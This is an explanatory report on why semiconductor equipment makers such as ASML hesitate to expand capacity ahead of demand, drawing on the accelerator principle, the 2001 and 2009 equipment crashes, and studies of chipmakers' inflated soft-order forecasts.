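# Why chip-tool makers hesitate to build capacity ahead of demand, and what would make them expand

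## What chip-tool makers sell and why their orders swing

Semiconductor equipment is the machinery inside a fab, the factory where a chipmaker turns silicon discs, called wafers, into chips. A few specialist companies, called toolmakers, build most of it. Their largest customers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States.

SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, expects toolmakers to sell $165.9 billion of equipment in 2026, 23% more than in 2025. Machines that make the chips on the wafer will account for about $144 billion of that. Test equipment will bring in $15.3 billion, and machines that assemble and package finished chips $6.7 billion. Producers of logic chips, which do the computing, will be the biggest buyers of wafer equipment, at $78 billion. Producers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, will spend $38.8 billion,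 and producers of NAND, its long-term storage, $13.9 billion.

### What the tools do

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab repeats much the same cycle of steps for each layer. ASML's *Strategic report* describes the cycle. A deposition tool lays a film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography system then projects the pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and an etching tool uses reactive gases to remove the material the pattern leaves uncovered. Some layers also need an implanter, which fires ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. Throughout, metrology and inspection tools measure the patterns and check for defects. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which can take up to six months.

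Toolmakers specialise in particular steps of chipmaking. Applied Materials has the widest range, including deposition, etching and implantation. Lam Research concentrates on etching and deposition, and KLA on inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron leads in the machines that coat and develop the resist, and also sells deposition and etching tools. ASML dominates lithography. A fab needs tools for all these steps, so a chipmaker gains little from extra etching tools if it cannot get the lithography systems to go with them.

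Lithography sets the size of the smallest features on a chip. For the finest layers of advanced chips, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) systems, which only ASML makes. The standard EUV systems are "low-NA" (NA, or numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics gather). Newer "high-NA" systems print sharper features, and ASML expects them to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. Chipmakers print most layers, even on advanced chips, with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) systems. The most capable of these are immersion systems, which print through a thin film of water.

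Chip-tool makers sell few machines for an industry of this size. ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025, on total sales of €32.7 billion. In July, ASML (2026) said its capacity for the year, meaning the number of tools that it and its suppliers can build, was around 65 low-NA EUV systems and 130 immersion systems.

### How a chipmaker buys a tool

Chipmakers start planning tool purchases long before they sign an order. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues followed this process between a major chipmaker and one of the largest toolmakers from 1999 to 2001. Large chipmakers forecast demand for their own chips two to five years ahead and revise the forecasts every month or quarter. They use these forecasts to estimate how much capacity each fab will need, and plan to buy more tools where existing ones fall short.

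The chipmaker then shares a soft order, which forecasts a purchase and gives the tool's specification and a requested delivery date. The chipmaker can change or cancel a soft order without paying. In the case Cohen and colleagues studied, the chipmaker listed how many tools it planned to acquire in each of the next seven quarters and updated the list every quarter. Such forecasts are often wrong. The chipmaker later places a firm order, which is binding and includes a delivery date.

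A toolmaker starts work on a tool by ordering subsystems from its suppliers and scheduling production. Building the tool typically took three to five months, and sometimes far longer, while customers pressed for delivery within three months of ordering. A toolmaker that waited for the firm order would therefore often deliver late, but starting on the soft order risked building a machine that nobody bought.

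After a tool is shipped, it is installed and then qualified, which means it must pass a series of trials before the fab can use it for commercial production. The whole cycle took about a year, and longer for some lithography tools. These figures are about 25 years old and predate the commercial use of EUV, so the sequence of stages is a better guide to the present than the durations.

The sequence also applies only to tools that already work. While a new type of tool is in development, a chipmaker may fund more than one supplier. Once it has settled the specification, it usually buys from a single supplier, which leaves it few alternatives if that supplier can't make enough tools.

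A toolmaker's backlog is the firm orders it has received but not yet filled. ASML reported a backlog of €38.8 billion in its report on 2025, or about fourteen months of sales at that year's rate.

### Why orders follow growth

A chipmaker buys tools mainly because it expects to sell more chips than its current tools can make. Economists call this derived demand. For long-lived machines, orders depend on how fast the stock of machines is growing and only weakly on its size.

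Suppose that chipmakers together run 1,000 tools of some kind. In a good year they expand this base by 20% and replace 5% of it, so they buy 200 tools for growth and 50 as replacements, 250 in all. If the new base of 1,200 grows by 10% in the second year, they buy 120 tools for growth and 60 as replacements, 180 in all. Orders fall by 28% even though chip capacity rises by 10%. If the base doesn't grow at all in the second year, chipmakers buy only the 60 replacements, and orders fall by 76% even though every fab is as large as before.

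In general, orders equal the installed base times the sum of the growth rate and the replacement rate. The table applies this formula to the second year, with an installed base of 1,200 and a replacement rate of 5%.

| Growth of the base in year two | Tools bought | Change from the 250 of year one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | −76% |
| 10% | 180 | −28% |
| 15.8% | 250 | none |
| 20% | 300 | +20% |
| 40% | 540 | +116% |
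| 100% | 1,260 | +404% |

Customers' growth has to stay near 16% just to keep toolmakers' orders level. Toolmakers can therefore have a downturn while their customers are still expanding quickly, and they have been through several severe downturns.

Clark (1917), in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*, described this relation, now known as the accelerator principle. Other economists had come close to it, but Armstrong (1954), in *The Acceleration Principle*, credits Clark with the first clear statement. Clark treated demand as the speed at which buyers take goods off the market, so that, in the words Armstrong quotes, "new construction depends upon acceleration".

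Clark returned to the subject in *Strategic Factors in Business Cycles* (1934) with figures for cars. Production fell by nearly 75% between 1929 and 1932, while the number of registered cars fell by little more than 9%. Production fell so much more partly because owners kept old cars for longer. Buyers can postpone replacement, so this seemingly steady part of demand shrinks in a slump and grows in a boom. If chipmakers in the example postponed all their replacements in a year without growth, they would buy no tools.

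Clark's arithmetic also shows that the swings are wider for longer-lived goods, because replacement then makes up less of normal output. Chip tools last a long time. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many with second or later owners. The 5% replacement rate in the example is probably too high for lithography, at least if a tool counts as replaced only when it is scrapped.

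### What else moves a toolmaker's sales

Economists have argued for decades over how much investment the accelerator principle explains. Armstrong defends the principle but quotes the economist A. D. Knox, who judged that other factors influence investment too strongly for the principle to explain it alone. Several of those factors matter for chip tools.

A chipmaker with idle tools can meet a rise in demand without ordering anything, so a recovery in chip sales may take time to reach the toolmaker. Buyers may also be cautious. HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator* describes firms that respond to a jump in demand by adding a little capacity, waiting to see whether the jump lasts, and then adding more. Buyers who do this spread their orders over several years, which softens the swings.

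Expectations can also raise orders. In January, ASML (2026) linked its record order intake to a "marked step-up" in customers' medium-term capacity plans, which it attributed to stronger confidence that AI-related demand would last. Because customers order for growth they expect, orders can rise before chip output does and fall if those expectations weaken.

New generations of chips create demand that the example omits. A fab that moves to a finer process needs new tools even if it processes no more wafers. SEMI attributes the sales growth it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 to technology migration as well as added capacity, as logic producers move to the "2-nanometre" generation and memory producers adopt finer DRAM processes and NAND chips with more layers. Migration gives toolmakers some business when capacity is flat, although a chipmaker short of cash can delay that too.

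Tools also get faster, so a fab needs fewer of them. ASML's current low-NA EUV model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it. ASML brought some machines already in customers' fabs up to that speed by upgrading them. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, such upgrades shifted a substantial part of its 2025 EUV revenue from system sales to service and upgrades. Upgrades let chipmakers increase output without waiting for another machine.

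Service and upgrades are the steadiest part of a toolmaker's income, because they depend largely on how many machines are already installed. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists the growing installed base among the main reasons these sales rose at ASML in 2025. They came to €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. In the second quarter of 2026 they made up 30% of revenue, or €2.76 billion of €9.33 billion.

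Service income only partly offsets a fall in tool sales. If a toolmaker earns a quarter of its revenue from service and its tool sales fall by 76%, as in the example, its total revenue drops by 57%, assuming prices and service income hold. Service income also does little for the assembly halls, trained assemblers and parts suppliers that exist to build new machines, because sales of those machines still fall by 76%.

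### The question a takeoff raises

A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, so its abilities and the demand for computing rise very fast over months or a few years. Chipmakers would then want to expand much faster than in an ordinary boom.

In the last row of the table, chipmakers that wanted to double their base in a single year would try to buy 1,260 tools from an industry that had just built 250. They could buy only as many as the toolmakers could build, which would depend on the toolmakers' earlier decisions about capacity. For comparison, as of July 2026, in what it called an extremely strong market, ASML plans to add 30% to both its low-NA EUV and its immersion capacity for 2027. That would take low-NA EUV from around 65 systems a year to about 85. It is investigating a further 30% for 2028.

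The same arithmetic shows why a toolmaker might hold back even if it expected the surge. Suppose the industry built 1,260 tools and the base reached 2,400. If growth then returned to 20%, the rate in the original good year, chipmakers would buy 600 tools, and more than half of the new capacity would sit idle. If growth stopped, they would buy 120, a fall of about 90%. A toolmaker that expands to meet a surge needs either another surge to follow or enough profit from the first to pay for the capacity. Would toolmakers build for a takeoff before it arrived, and if not, how fast could they respond once it began?

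## Checking the record: what past crashes did to toolmakers

Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment have fallen by more than half twice this century, from 2000 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2009. Downturns in 2019 and 2023 barely reduced the total. If toolmakers hold back because of the two crashes, it matters how deep and long those were and whether managers still act on them.

### Reading the sales figures

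SEMI and its Japanese counterpart collect monthly figures from toolmakers. Billings are the value of tools shipped and invoiced, and bookings are new orders. When bookings drop below billings, toolmakers' backlogs shrink.

The table gives yearly billings around the four peaks. The totals for 2000 and 2001 come from Semiconductor Digest (2002), and the 2002 total comes from *SEMI Survey Forecasts Growth* (2003). The 2008 total comes from Barak's *Semiconductor industry in trouble as recession worsens* (2009), and the 2007 figure is calculated from the 31% fall that Barak reports for 2008. The totals for 2009 and 2010 come from SEMI (2011), and those from 2017 on come from SEMI (2019, 2020, 2022, 2024, 2026).

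| Year | Sales, $ billion | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 47.7 | +87% |
| 2001 | 28.1 | −41% |
| 2002 | 19.8 | −30% |
| 2007 | about 42.8 | +6% |
| 2008 | 29.5 | −31% |
| 2009 | 15.9 | −46% |
| 2010 | 39.5 | +148% |
| 2017 | 56.6 | not given |
| 2018 | 64.5 | +14% |
| 2019 | 59.8 | −7% |
| 2020 | 71.2 | +19% |
| 2021 | 102.6 | +44% |
| 2022 | 107.6 | +5% |
| 2023 | 106.3 | −1% |
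| 2024 | 117.1 | +10% |
| 2025 | 135.1 | +15% |

Toolmakers' sales fell by 58% from their 2000 peak to 2002, and by 63% from their 2007 peak to 2009. According to SEMI (2017), sales did not pass the 2000 record until 2017, even without adjusting for inflation. In 2010, sales were still 8% below their 2007 level. They recovered faster from the recent dips, passing the 2018 peak in 2020 and the 2022 peak in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), toolmakers billed $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than they billed in all of 2000.

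Yearly totals understate how fast a toolmaker's business can shrink. Vision Systems Design's *Worldwide semiconductor-equipment market dives 55.6%* (2001) puts billings at $5.63 billion in the third quarter of 2001, against $12.98 billion a year earlier. Orders fell even further and were 67% lower in the last quarter of 2001 than a year earlier, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*.

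Percentages can also overstate a crash when the year before was unusually strong. Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI forecast shows equipment industry anticipates 38% decline in FY01* (2001) noted that 2001 combined the steepest fall in the industry's history with its second-largest sales. The 87% rise in 2000 implies sales of about $25.5 billion in 1999, so a toolmaker that had kept its 1999 capacity and market share would have been fully busy in 2001. The firms with idle factory space that year were those that had expanded to meet 2000's demand. In 2002, even a toolmaker that had stayed at its 1999 capacity would have had about a fifth of it idle.

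### The crash of 2001 and 2002

ASML entered 2001 with a backlog of 255 systems. On 5 July, ASML (2001) announced that postponements and cancellations had caused a "sudden and sharp decline" in its backlog. Even firm orders did not bind every customer in that crash, which is a reason to be cautious about ASML's present backlog, although today's contracts may be stricter.

Two weeks later ASML reported a loss of €96 million for the first half of the year, after a profit of €149 million in the same months of 2000. According to The Register (2001), sales were down 24%, and chief executive Doug Dunn asked why customers would buy new machines when they weren't using the ones they had. Part of the loss came from ASML's purchase in May of an American rival, Silicon Valley Group, which it expected to bring about €50 million of one-off merger costs.

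The purchase also makes the longer record harder to interpret, because ASML restated earlier years as if the two companies had always been one. On that basis, ASML had sales of €1.64 billion in 1999, €3.06 billion in 2000 and €1.84 billion in 2001. The drop is clearer in the half-year figures, with sales falling from about €1.73 billion in the second half of 2000 to about €0.83 billion in the second half of 2001.

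ASML, which then had about 8,000 employees, cut jobs in 2001. In December 2002 it announced 1,450 more cuts, 700 of them in its core lithography business, and said it would sell or close loss-making American operations, as Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported. ASML had increased its total sales in 2002 but was still struggling to break even in a market less than half its size two years earlier.

Chipmakers' sales were no longer falling by then. Vision Systems Design's *SIA sees 19.8% revenue growth in 2003* (2003) reports that worldwide chip sales grew 1.3% in 2002. Tool sales fell 30% that year. The accelerator principle predicts roughly this pattern when customers have stopped growing and have spare tools. According to *Chip Making Equipment Sales Slide*, the research firm Gartner described a second wave of trouble late in the year, when chipmakers lowered their spending plans and again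 postponed or cancelled equipment orders.

ASML's history makes the crash look milder than it was for toolmakers in general. If its sales rose in 2002 while the industry total fell by 30%, the other toolmakers' combined sales fell by more than 30%. By 2006 ASML was selling more than it had in 2000, eleven years before the industry as a whole did.

### The crash of 2008 and 2009

Tool sales were falling well before the financial crisis became acute in September 2008. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reported billings of $7.83 billion for the second quarter, 29% less than a year earlier. Bookings were $6.99 billion, so toolmakers received 89 cents in new orders for every dollar they billed. Memory-chip makers had already begun to cut back. Equipment spending in Taiwan fell by half, from $10.65 billion in 2007 to $5.01 billion in 2008, and Barak attributes the drop to them.

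Chip sales fell by only 2.8% in 2008, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008* (2009), while tool sales fell by 31%. By December, however, monthly chip sales were 22% lower than a year earlier, and 2009 was much worse for toolmakers.

ASML's net sales fell from €3.77 billion in 2007 to €2.95 billion in 2008 and €1.60 billion in 2009, a drop of 58% in two years. Gross profit, which is sales less the cost of making and servicing what was sold, fell by 70%. Sales then rose to €4.51 billion in 2010, nearly three times the 2009 figure.

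Most of ASML's jump in sales in 2010 was a recovery to its earlier level. Sales that year were 20% above those of 2007, and only that increase required more output than the company had managed before. The jump therefore doesn't show that a toolmaker can triple its output in a year if customers ask. The industry's sales rose by a record 148% in 2010 but remained below their old level, because a 63% fall takes a 169% rise to undo.

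Years when sales rose well above any earlier level are better evidence of how fast toolmakers can expand. SEMI estimated sales of $29.6 billion for 2001, which would have made it the second-largest year on record. No year before 2000 can therefore have exceeded that figure, which means sales in 2000 were at least 60% higher than in any earlier year. Sales in 2021 were 44% above the previous record, set in 2020. Both increases are in dollars and include higher prices and a shift towards more expensive machines, so the number of tools probably grew by less.

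### Why 2019 and 2023 were milder

The 2019 downturn came from memory chips, and most of it doesn't show in the worldwide total of equipment sales. Sales to South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, fell 44%, from $17.7 billion to $10.0 billion. Sales to Taiwan, where TSMC makes logic chips, rose 68%, and sales to North America rose 40%. For a toolmaker that sold mainly to Korean memory fabs, 2019 was about as bad as 2001 had been for the whole industry.

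In 2023 Chinese demand again helped offset weaker sales elsewhere. Sales to Taiwan fell by 27% and sales to Korea by 7%, which SEMI attributed partly to excess stocks of memory chips. Sales to China rose by 29%, and total sales fell by just 1.3%. Sales of assembly and packaging machines fell by 30%, while sales of wafer-processing machines rose by 1%.

Chip-tool sales outside China fell by about 15% between 2022 and 2024, a downturn that doesn't show up in the worldwide totals. They went from about $79 billion in 2022 to $70 billion in 2023 and $68 billion in 2024, and didn't pass their old peak until 2025.

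The recent cycles were mild because chipmakers in different countries and lines of business cut back at different times, but they may not keep doing so. According to SEMI, tool sales to Taiwan rose by 90% in 2025 on demand for AI and other high-performance computing. Sales to Korea rose by 26%, largely on investment in DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors use. In 2019, strong demand for logic tools could make up for weak demand for memory tools. If AI now drives demand for both, a fall in AI spending would reduce demand for both at once, so two shallow downturns are weak evidence that deep ones are over.

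### ASML's plan for 2025

Toolmakers sometimes announce large expansions well ahead of orders. In November 2022, near the end of two record years, ASML (2022) announced plans to raise its yearly capacity to 90 EUV and 600 DUV systems by 2025 or 2026, and to 20 high-NA EUV systems by 2027 or 2028. In its slides for investors, ASML (2022) specified that the 90 EUV systems were low-NA machines and reasoned that chipmakers would have to add capacity for more than 780,000 wafers a month every year for the rest of the decade. ASML also said it was "preparing for cyclicality" and wanted to share the risks and rewards fairly with others.

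Within weeks, Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, called ASML's demand model "highly questionable". Their main objection concerned inefficient capacity, ASML's term for fabs that exist because governments want chips made at home or because contract chipmakers are competing for the same business. ASML expected such fabs to make up 10% of the world's capacity by 2030 and 20% of the capacity added between 2025 and 2030, though by its own account there had been none in 2015. Patel and Ahmad partly accepted the idea, but noted that fabs normally run at about 80% of capacity and asked whether the surplus would lower that to about 73%. A chipmaker with that much slack has little reason to order tools. They also pointed out that part of the growth would be in older types of chip, where ASML has competitors.

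By 2025 ASML was well short of the plan. Even if all 535 systems it sold that year were new EUV or DUV systems, the total was 155 below the 690 it had planned to be able to build. It has capacity for about 65 low-NA EUV systems in 2026, 28% below the planned 90, and the expansion planned for 2027 would still leave it slightly short.

The shortfall was smaller for chipmakers than the machine count suggests. The current low-NA model is 37% faster than the one before it, so 65 new machines can do the work of about 89 old ones. ASML may have allowed for some of that improvement when it chose the figure of 90. Its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion was also within its forecast range of €30 billion to €40 billion.

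Patel and Ahmad were right to doubt that the planned capacity would be needed on schedule, though the shortfall alone doesn't prove their reasons were right. If ASML had made room for 90 low-NA systems on schedule, it would probably have had idle capacity until its customers raised their plans around the end of 2025, but it could then have sold more machines in 2026. It is safer to treat a toolmaker's published capacity target as the most it will build if demand holds up, and to check the target each year against its shipments.

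### What toolmakers expected at the time

SEMI bases its forecasts largely on what toolmakers tell it, so old forecasts are a fair guide to what the industry expected at the time. The table compares three sets of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts come from Machine Design's *Semi mfg equipment shipments hit $11.2 billion*, Circuits Assembly (2008) and SEMI (2018).

| When SEMI made the forecast | Year it applied to | Forecast | Outcome |
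|---|---|---|---|
| During 2001 | 2001 | −27% | −41% |
| During 2001 | 2002 | +3% | −30% |
| December 2008 | 2009 | −21% | −46% |
| December 2008 | 2010 | +31% | +148% |
| December 2018 | 2019 | −4% | −7% |
| December 2018 | 2020 | +21% | +19% |

In the deep crashes, forecasts were badly wrong, and the industry kept expecting recovery too soon. In January 2002, Vision Systems Design published *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). That March, SEMI's president, Stanley Myers, saw an "apparent bottoming" of the cycle, according to Semiconductor Digest, but sales then fell by another 30%.

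In December 2008, SEMI based its outlook for 2010 on "patterns of previous industry recoveries" because, Myers explained, toolmakers could see almost nothing of the business ahead. The earlier recoveries were a poor guide. Sales fell about twice as far as SEMI expected in 2009, then rose almost five times as fast as expected in 2010.

Toolmakers have also expected downturns that didn't come. At the end of 2003, they predicted that sales would shrink by 6.6% in 2006, to about $33 billion. Later figures imply that sales in 2006 were about $40 billion. In December 2025, SEMI forecast record sales of $156 billion for 2027, but by the following July it expected sales to exceed that amount in 2026.

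The 2018 forecasts were good, but 2019 was a mild year. The record has only two deep crashes and two shallow downturns, so nobody can estimate with much confidence how often crashes come or how deep the next one will be. Judging by these, yearly sales might fall by anywhere from a few percent to more than half, and might take anywhere from two years to well over a decade to recover.

### How small changes become large ones

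Makers of other machines have had the same trouble for much longer. *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (Anderson, Fine and colleagues, 1995 draft of a paper published in 2000) studied American makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal. The American economy normally grew or shrank by 2% or 3% a year, while orders for machine tools could change by more than 50%.

Anderson and colleagues' explanation starts from the accelerator principle: if a customer replaces 10% of its machines each year, a lasting 5% rise in its own orders raises its machine orders by half. They built a computer simulation of one manufacturer and one machine maker to see how this affects the machine maker. The manufacturer forecasts demand from its past orders and buys machines to match, while the machine maker forecasts from the manufacturer's orders and hires workers accordingly. New workers are half as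 productive as experienced ones, take about five years to train and use some of their trainers' time.

The researchers fed the model American manufacturing output from 1960 to 1992. Without any special tuning, it roughly reproduced the size and timing of the real swings in machine-tool orders and sales. They also simulated a single, lasting 8% rise in the manufacturer's orders. The machine maker needed about two and a half years to hire enough people to start reducing its backlog. It then hired slightly too many and had to let some go around the seventh year.

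Repeated swings in orders made the machine maker less productive even when average demand stayed the same. When the manufacturer's orders swung through a range of 40%, the machine maker needed 11.8 workers on average to do the work of 10, because it kept losing experienced people in slumps and training new ones in booms. The share of trainees in its workforce rose from 33% to 47%. A machine maker that looked further back when forecasting kept more of its skilled workers, but this did not steady its orders. Only the manufacturer could steady them, by basing its purchases on a longer view of demand.

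The model leaves out cancellations, and the swings grew when the researchers added them. It also measures capacity only in workers, whereas a lithography maker also needs special halls and scarce parts, so the model's delays are probably too short for chip tools.

### Do managers hesitate because they remember?

People in the industry do talk about the cycle. In 2001 Myers called growth like that of 2000 "not desirable" over the long term in a cyclical business, and ASML mentioned cyclicality in the same sentence as its plan to expand. These remarks show that executives expect swings, but not that remembering a crash makes them more cautious than a newcomer would be after seeing the same sales figures.

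Toolmakers' behavior is hard to interpret for the same reason. A toolmaker worried about a crash might hire temporary staff, or buy more parts from suppliers so that it owns less plant itself. But managers who had never lived through a crash might do the same after looking at the table of yearly sales.

In Anderson and colleagues' model, a machine maker can be slow to expand even though crashes more than five years earlier barely affect its forecast. Each month, the forecast closes one-eighteenth of the gap between itself and current orders. If orders doubled and stayed there, the firm would be planning for 49% more work after one year, 63% more after 18 months and 86% more after three years. Its hiring would lag further behind. From the outside, the firm would seem to distrust the boom, but orders more than five years old carry less than 4% of the weight in its forecast.

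An ordinary forecast is therefore enough to explain slow expansion and long backlogs, but memories of past crashes could also play a part. A firm that has been through a bad crash might average its orders over three years instead of one, in which case past losses would affect expansion by changing how the firm forecasts.

Toolmakers have also lost business by being too cautious. American machine-tool makers used to let backlogs build up in good years to avoid idle capacity in bad ones. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese firms that delivered much faster took a large part of their market. Toolmakers that compete in etching or deposition could lose market share in the same way if they expand too slowly. ASML faces less of this risk in EUV, where customers have no other supplier.

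A guarantee would separate the two explanations better than anything managers say. If a chipmaker promised to cover the cost of idle capacity, and the toolmaker had the parts and skilled workers to expand but still refused, fear left over from past crashes would become a more likely reason. Until there is such evidence, it makes sense to assume that toolmakers are responding to the risk they face now and would build more if someone reduced it.

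Suppliers do remember how individual customers have treated them. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues followed more than 3,000 orders between one very large chipmaker and 78 toolmakers over two years (*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, 2005). Toolmakers that had seen more of this customer's forecast orders cancelled were slower to deliver its later ones. This memory spans months rather than decades and concerns one buyer's reliability, not the state of the market. Such cancellations give a toolmaker good reason to discount what a customer says it will buy.

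## Turning a customer's forecast into expected orders

Before acting on soft orders, a toolmaker has to estimate how many of the forecast tools a customer will buy and when the customer will want them. Customers make this harder because they benefit from forecasting more tools than they expect to need.

### Why chipmakers overstate and toolmakers discount

A chipmaker loses far more from a missing tool than from forecasting one it turns out not to need, because it can cancel a soft order for free. One late machine can leave much of a fab idle, and Terwiesch and colleagues cite industry estimates that each hour's delay in installing capacity costs more than $100,000. At that rate, a day's delay costs more than the average tool in their data, which sold for about $1.4 million.

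The toolmaker, by contrast, stands to lose more from a cancelled order than from a late delivery. If it starts on a soft order and the customer cancels, it has paid for parts and labour and used capacity that another customer might have wanted. If it waits for the firm order and delivers late, most of the loss falls on the chipmaker, which usually has no other supplier for that tool. The toolmaker mainly risks losing the next-generation contract.

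Terwiesch and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated.

| | Toolmaker trusts the forecast | Toolmaker waits for the firm order |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker forecasts honestly** | Work starts early on tools the chipmaker wants | Chipmaker bears the cost of delay |
| **Chipmaker inflates its forecast** | Toolmaker bears the cost of unsold stock and cancellations | The forecast is worthless and tools arrive late |

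The chipmaker does best to inflate its forecasts whether or not the toolmaker trusts them. If the toolmaker trusts them, extra soft orders reserve capacity for free, and if it discounts them, an honest chipmaker gets too little. The toolmaker is safer waiting in both cases, since even honest forecasts change. So the chipmaker inflates and the toolmaker waits (the bottom right-hand box), though both would prefer honest forecasts that the toolmaker trusts (the top left).

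This reasoning is strongest for a single transaction with a toolmaker that has no rivals. Companies that trade for years can reward honesty and punish exaggeration, and a toolmaker with competitors loses business by delivering late. Exaggeration also does harm mainly because its size varies. If a chipmaker always forecast twice what it needed, the toolmaker could halve every forecast, but exaggeration tends to grow when tools are scarce.

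### Phantom orders in a shortage

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) identified rationing as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders widen along a supply chain. When a supplier can't fill all its orders and divides what it has in proportion to them, each buyer gets more by ordering more. They called the resulting demand, which never turns into purchases, phantom orders.

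Suppose a toolmaker can build 60 tools, and two chipmakers need 50 each. If both ask for 50, each gets 30. If one asks for 100 while the other still asks for 50, the first gets 40 and the second 20. The second chipmaker therefore asks for 100 as well, and each gets 30 again.

The chipmakers have gained nothing, but the toolmaker now has forecasts for 200 tools when its customers need 100. If it believed them, it would more than triple its capacity. Once it could build 100 tools, each chipmaker would get the 50 it needed and drop the other 50. Half the apparent demand would disappear even though chip sales had not fallen.

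A toolmaker that suspects this may expand too little. Cohen and colleagues describe how Boeing's suppliers apparently doubted its forecast of strong growth in 1997. Boeing ran short of parts and struggled to raise production of its 747. The suppliers' caution looked wise a year later, after the Asian financial crisis, but Boeing had needed the parts in 1997.

### One chipmaker and one toolmaker

Cohen and colleagues tried to measure how much a toolmaker discounts forecasts, using 18 months of data starting in January 1999. Of 143 soft orders, the chipmaker cancelled 43 and turned 100 into firm orders, but it changed the delivery date of 76 of those 100. Only 24 soft orders, about one in six, became firm orders with their original delivery date.

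The researchers then asked what costs would make the toolmaker's behavior sensible. They considered three:

- the cost of each month that a tool is late;
- the cost of each month that a finished tool waits because the customer doesn't want it yet, called the holding cost;
- the cost of each month of work on an order that the customer later cancels.

With the cost of delay set at 1, the estimated cost of cancellation was 2.1 and the estimated holding cost was 3.0. The toolmaker therefore behaved as if finishing a month early were three times as bad as finishing a month late. For the two companies together, finishing late was almost certainly worse, because leaving fab equipment idle costs far more than storing a finished machine.

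The estimates come from a formula for the best date to start work. Write *g* for the monthly cost of delay, *h* for the holding cost and *c* for the cancellation cost. Let *p* be the chance that the customer cancels, *G* the chance that it has confirmed or cancelled the order by the start date, and *F* the chance that a tool started on that date will be late. The best start date satisfies

*p c G* + (1 − *p*)(*g* + *h*) *F* = *p c* + (1 − *p*) *h*

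The formula balances the gains and losses from waiting slightly longer. Waiting saves holding costs if the tool would have been early, and it saves wasted work if the customer is going to cancel but hasn't yet done so. It adds to the cost of delay if the tool would have been late anyway. Solving for the chance of lateness gives

*F* = [(1 − *p*) *h* + *p c* (1 − *G*)] / [(1 − *p*)(*g* + *h*)]

If the customer never cancels, *p* is zero and the formula reduces to *h* / (*g* + *h*). With the estimated costs, that is 3.03 / 4.03, or 75%. Even with such a customer, the toolmaker would accept a 75% chance of being late, because the estimated cost of finishing early is about three times the cost of finishing late by the same amount of time.

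Cancellations raise the chance of lateness that the toolmaker accepts. Suppose the customer cancels 30% of its orders and has settled half of them by the start date. The top of the fraction is then 0.7 × 3.03 + 0.3 × 2.11 × 0.5, or about 2.44. The bottom is 0.7 × 4.03, or about 2.82, so the toolmaker accepts an 86% chance of lateness. Half is realistic, because the curve the researchers fitted to their data implies that the customer had settled half its soft orders a little over three months after placing them.

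The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Where the customer cancels some orders, we assume that half are settled by the start date.

| Costs | Share cancelled | Chance of lateness the toolmaker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | None | 50% |
| As estimated | None | 75% |
| As estimated | 30% | 86% |
| As estimated | 47% | 98% |
| As estimated, but delay costs twice as much | 30% | 69% |

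At a cancellation rate of 47%, the toolmaker would ignore the forecast almost completely. These percentages come from the formula rather than from a count of late machines. The delays themselves were short, averaging a little under 0.4 months in the researchers' model. Doubling the cost of delay, for example through a penalty for late delivery, would have cut that average by only 0.15 months.

The costs are also less certain than the number of decimal places implies. The toolmaker had kept no record of when it started each tool, so the researchers inferred the start dates from the finish dates and an estimate of production time. They also assumed that the toolmaker acted rationally to minimise its costs. Their analysis therefore can't distinguish a company that started late to avoid holding costs from one that started late because it was disorganised or its suppliers had let it down. The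 researchers did check for congestion and found that production times differed by at most 0.7 months between half-years, so a shortage of capacity probably explains only part of the delay.

### Seventy-eight toolmakers and the same customer's habits

Terwiesch and colleagues followed 78 toolmakers, which makes their data a better test than a single toolmaker that might be unusual. The data cover 3,031 orders between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm, compared with 70% in the smaller study. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the later data run well into the crash of 2001.

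One order shows how hard it could be to plan around such a customer. In October 1999 the chipmaker forecast that it would need a tool on 30 December 2000. It later moved the date to 14 September, then to 16 August, and then back to 14 September. The toolmaker delivered on 30 October, more than six weeks after the last requested date but two months before the first. Across all the orders, the chipmaker's changes to the delivery date added up to an average of 3.8 months per order, counting moves in both directions.

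Delivery took about a week longer for each month by which the chipmaker moved an order's date. An order also took longer if the chipmaker had recently moved the dates of other orders with the same toolmaker, even if this order's date hadn't changed. The second result is better evidence that the toolmaker had lost trust in the chipmaker, because rescheduling one machine needn't delay another, though it might by disrupting the toolmaker's schedule.

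Deliveries slowed after cancellations much more in upturns, defined as periods when the industry's new orders exceeded its shipments. The estimates imply that if the share of recent orders cancelled rose by ten percentage points, the chance of an outstanding tool arriving at any given moment fell by about 5% in a downturn and 25% in an upturn. A busy toolmaker has other customers to serve, so it can put an unreliable one at the back of the queue. The size of the resulting delay is unclear. The paper gives 1.6 days for each extra percentage point of cancellations in one place, and in another between 7.6 and 91.2 days, depending on market conditions and how often the customer already cancels.

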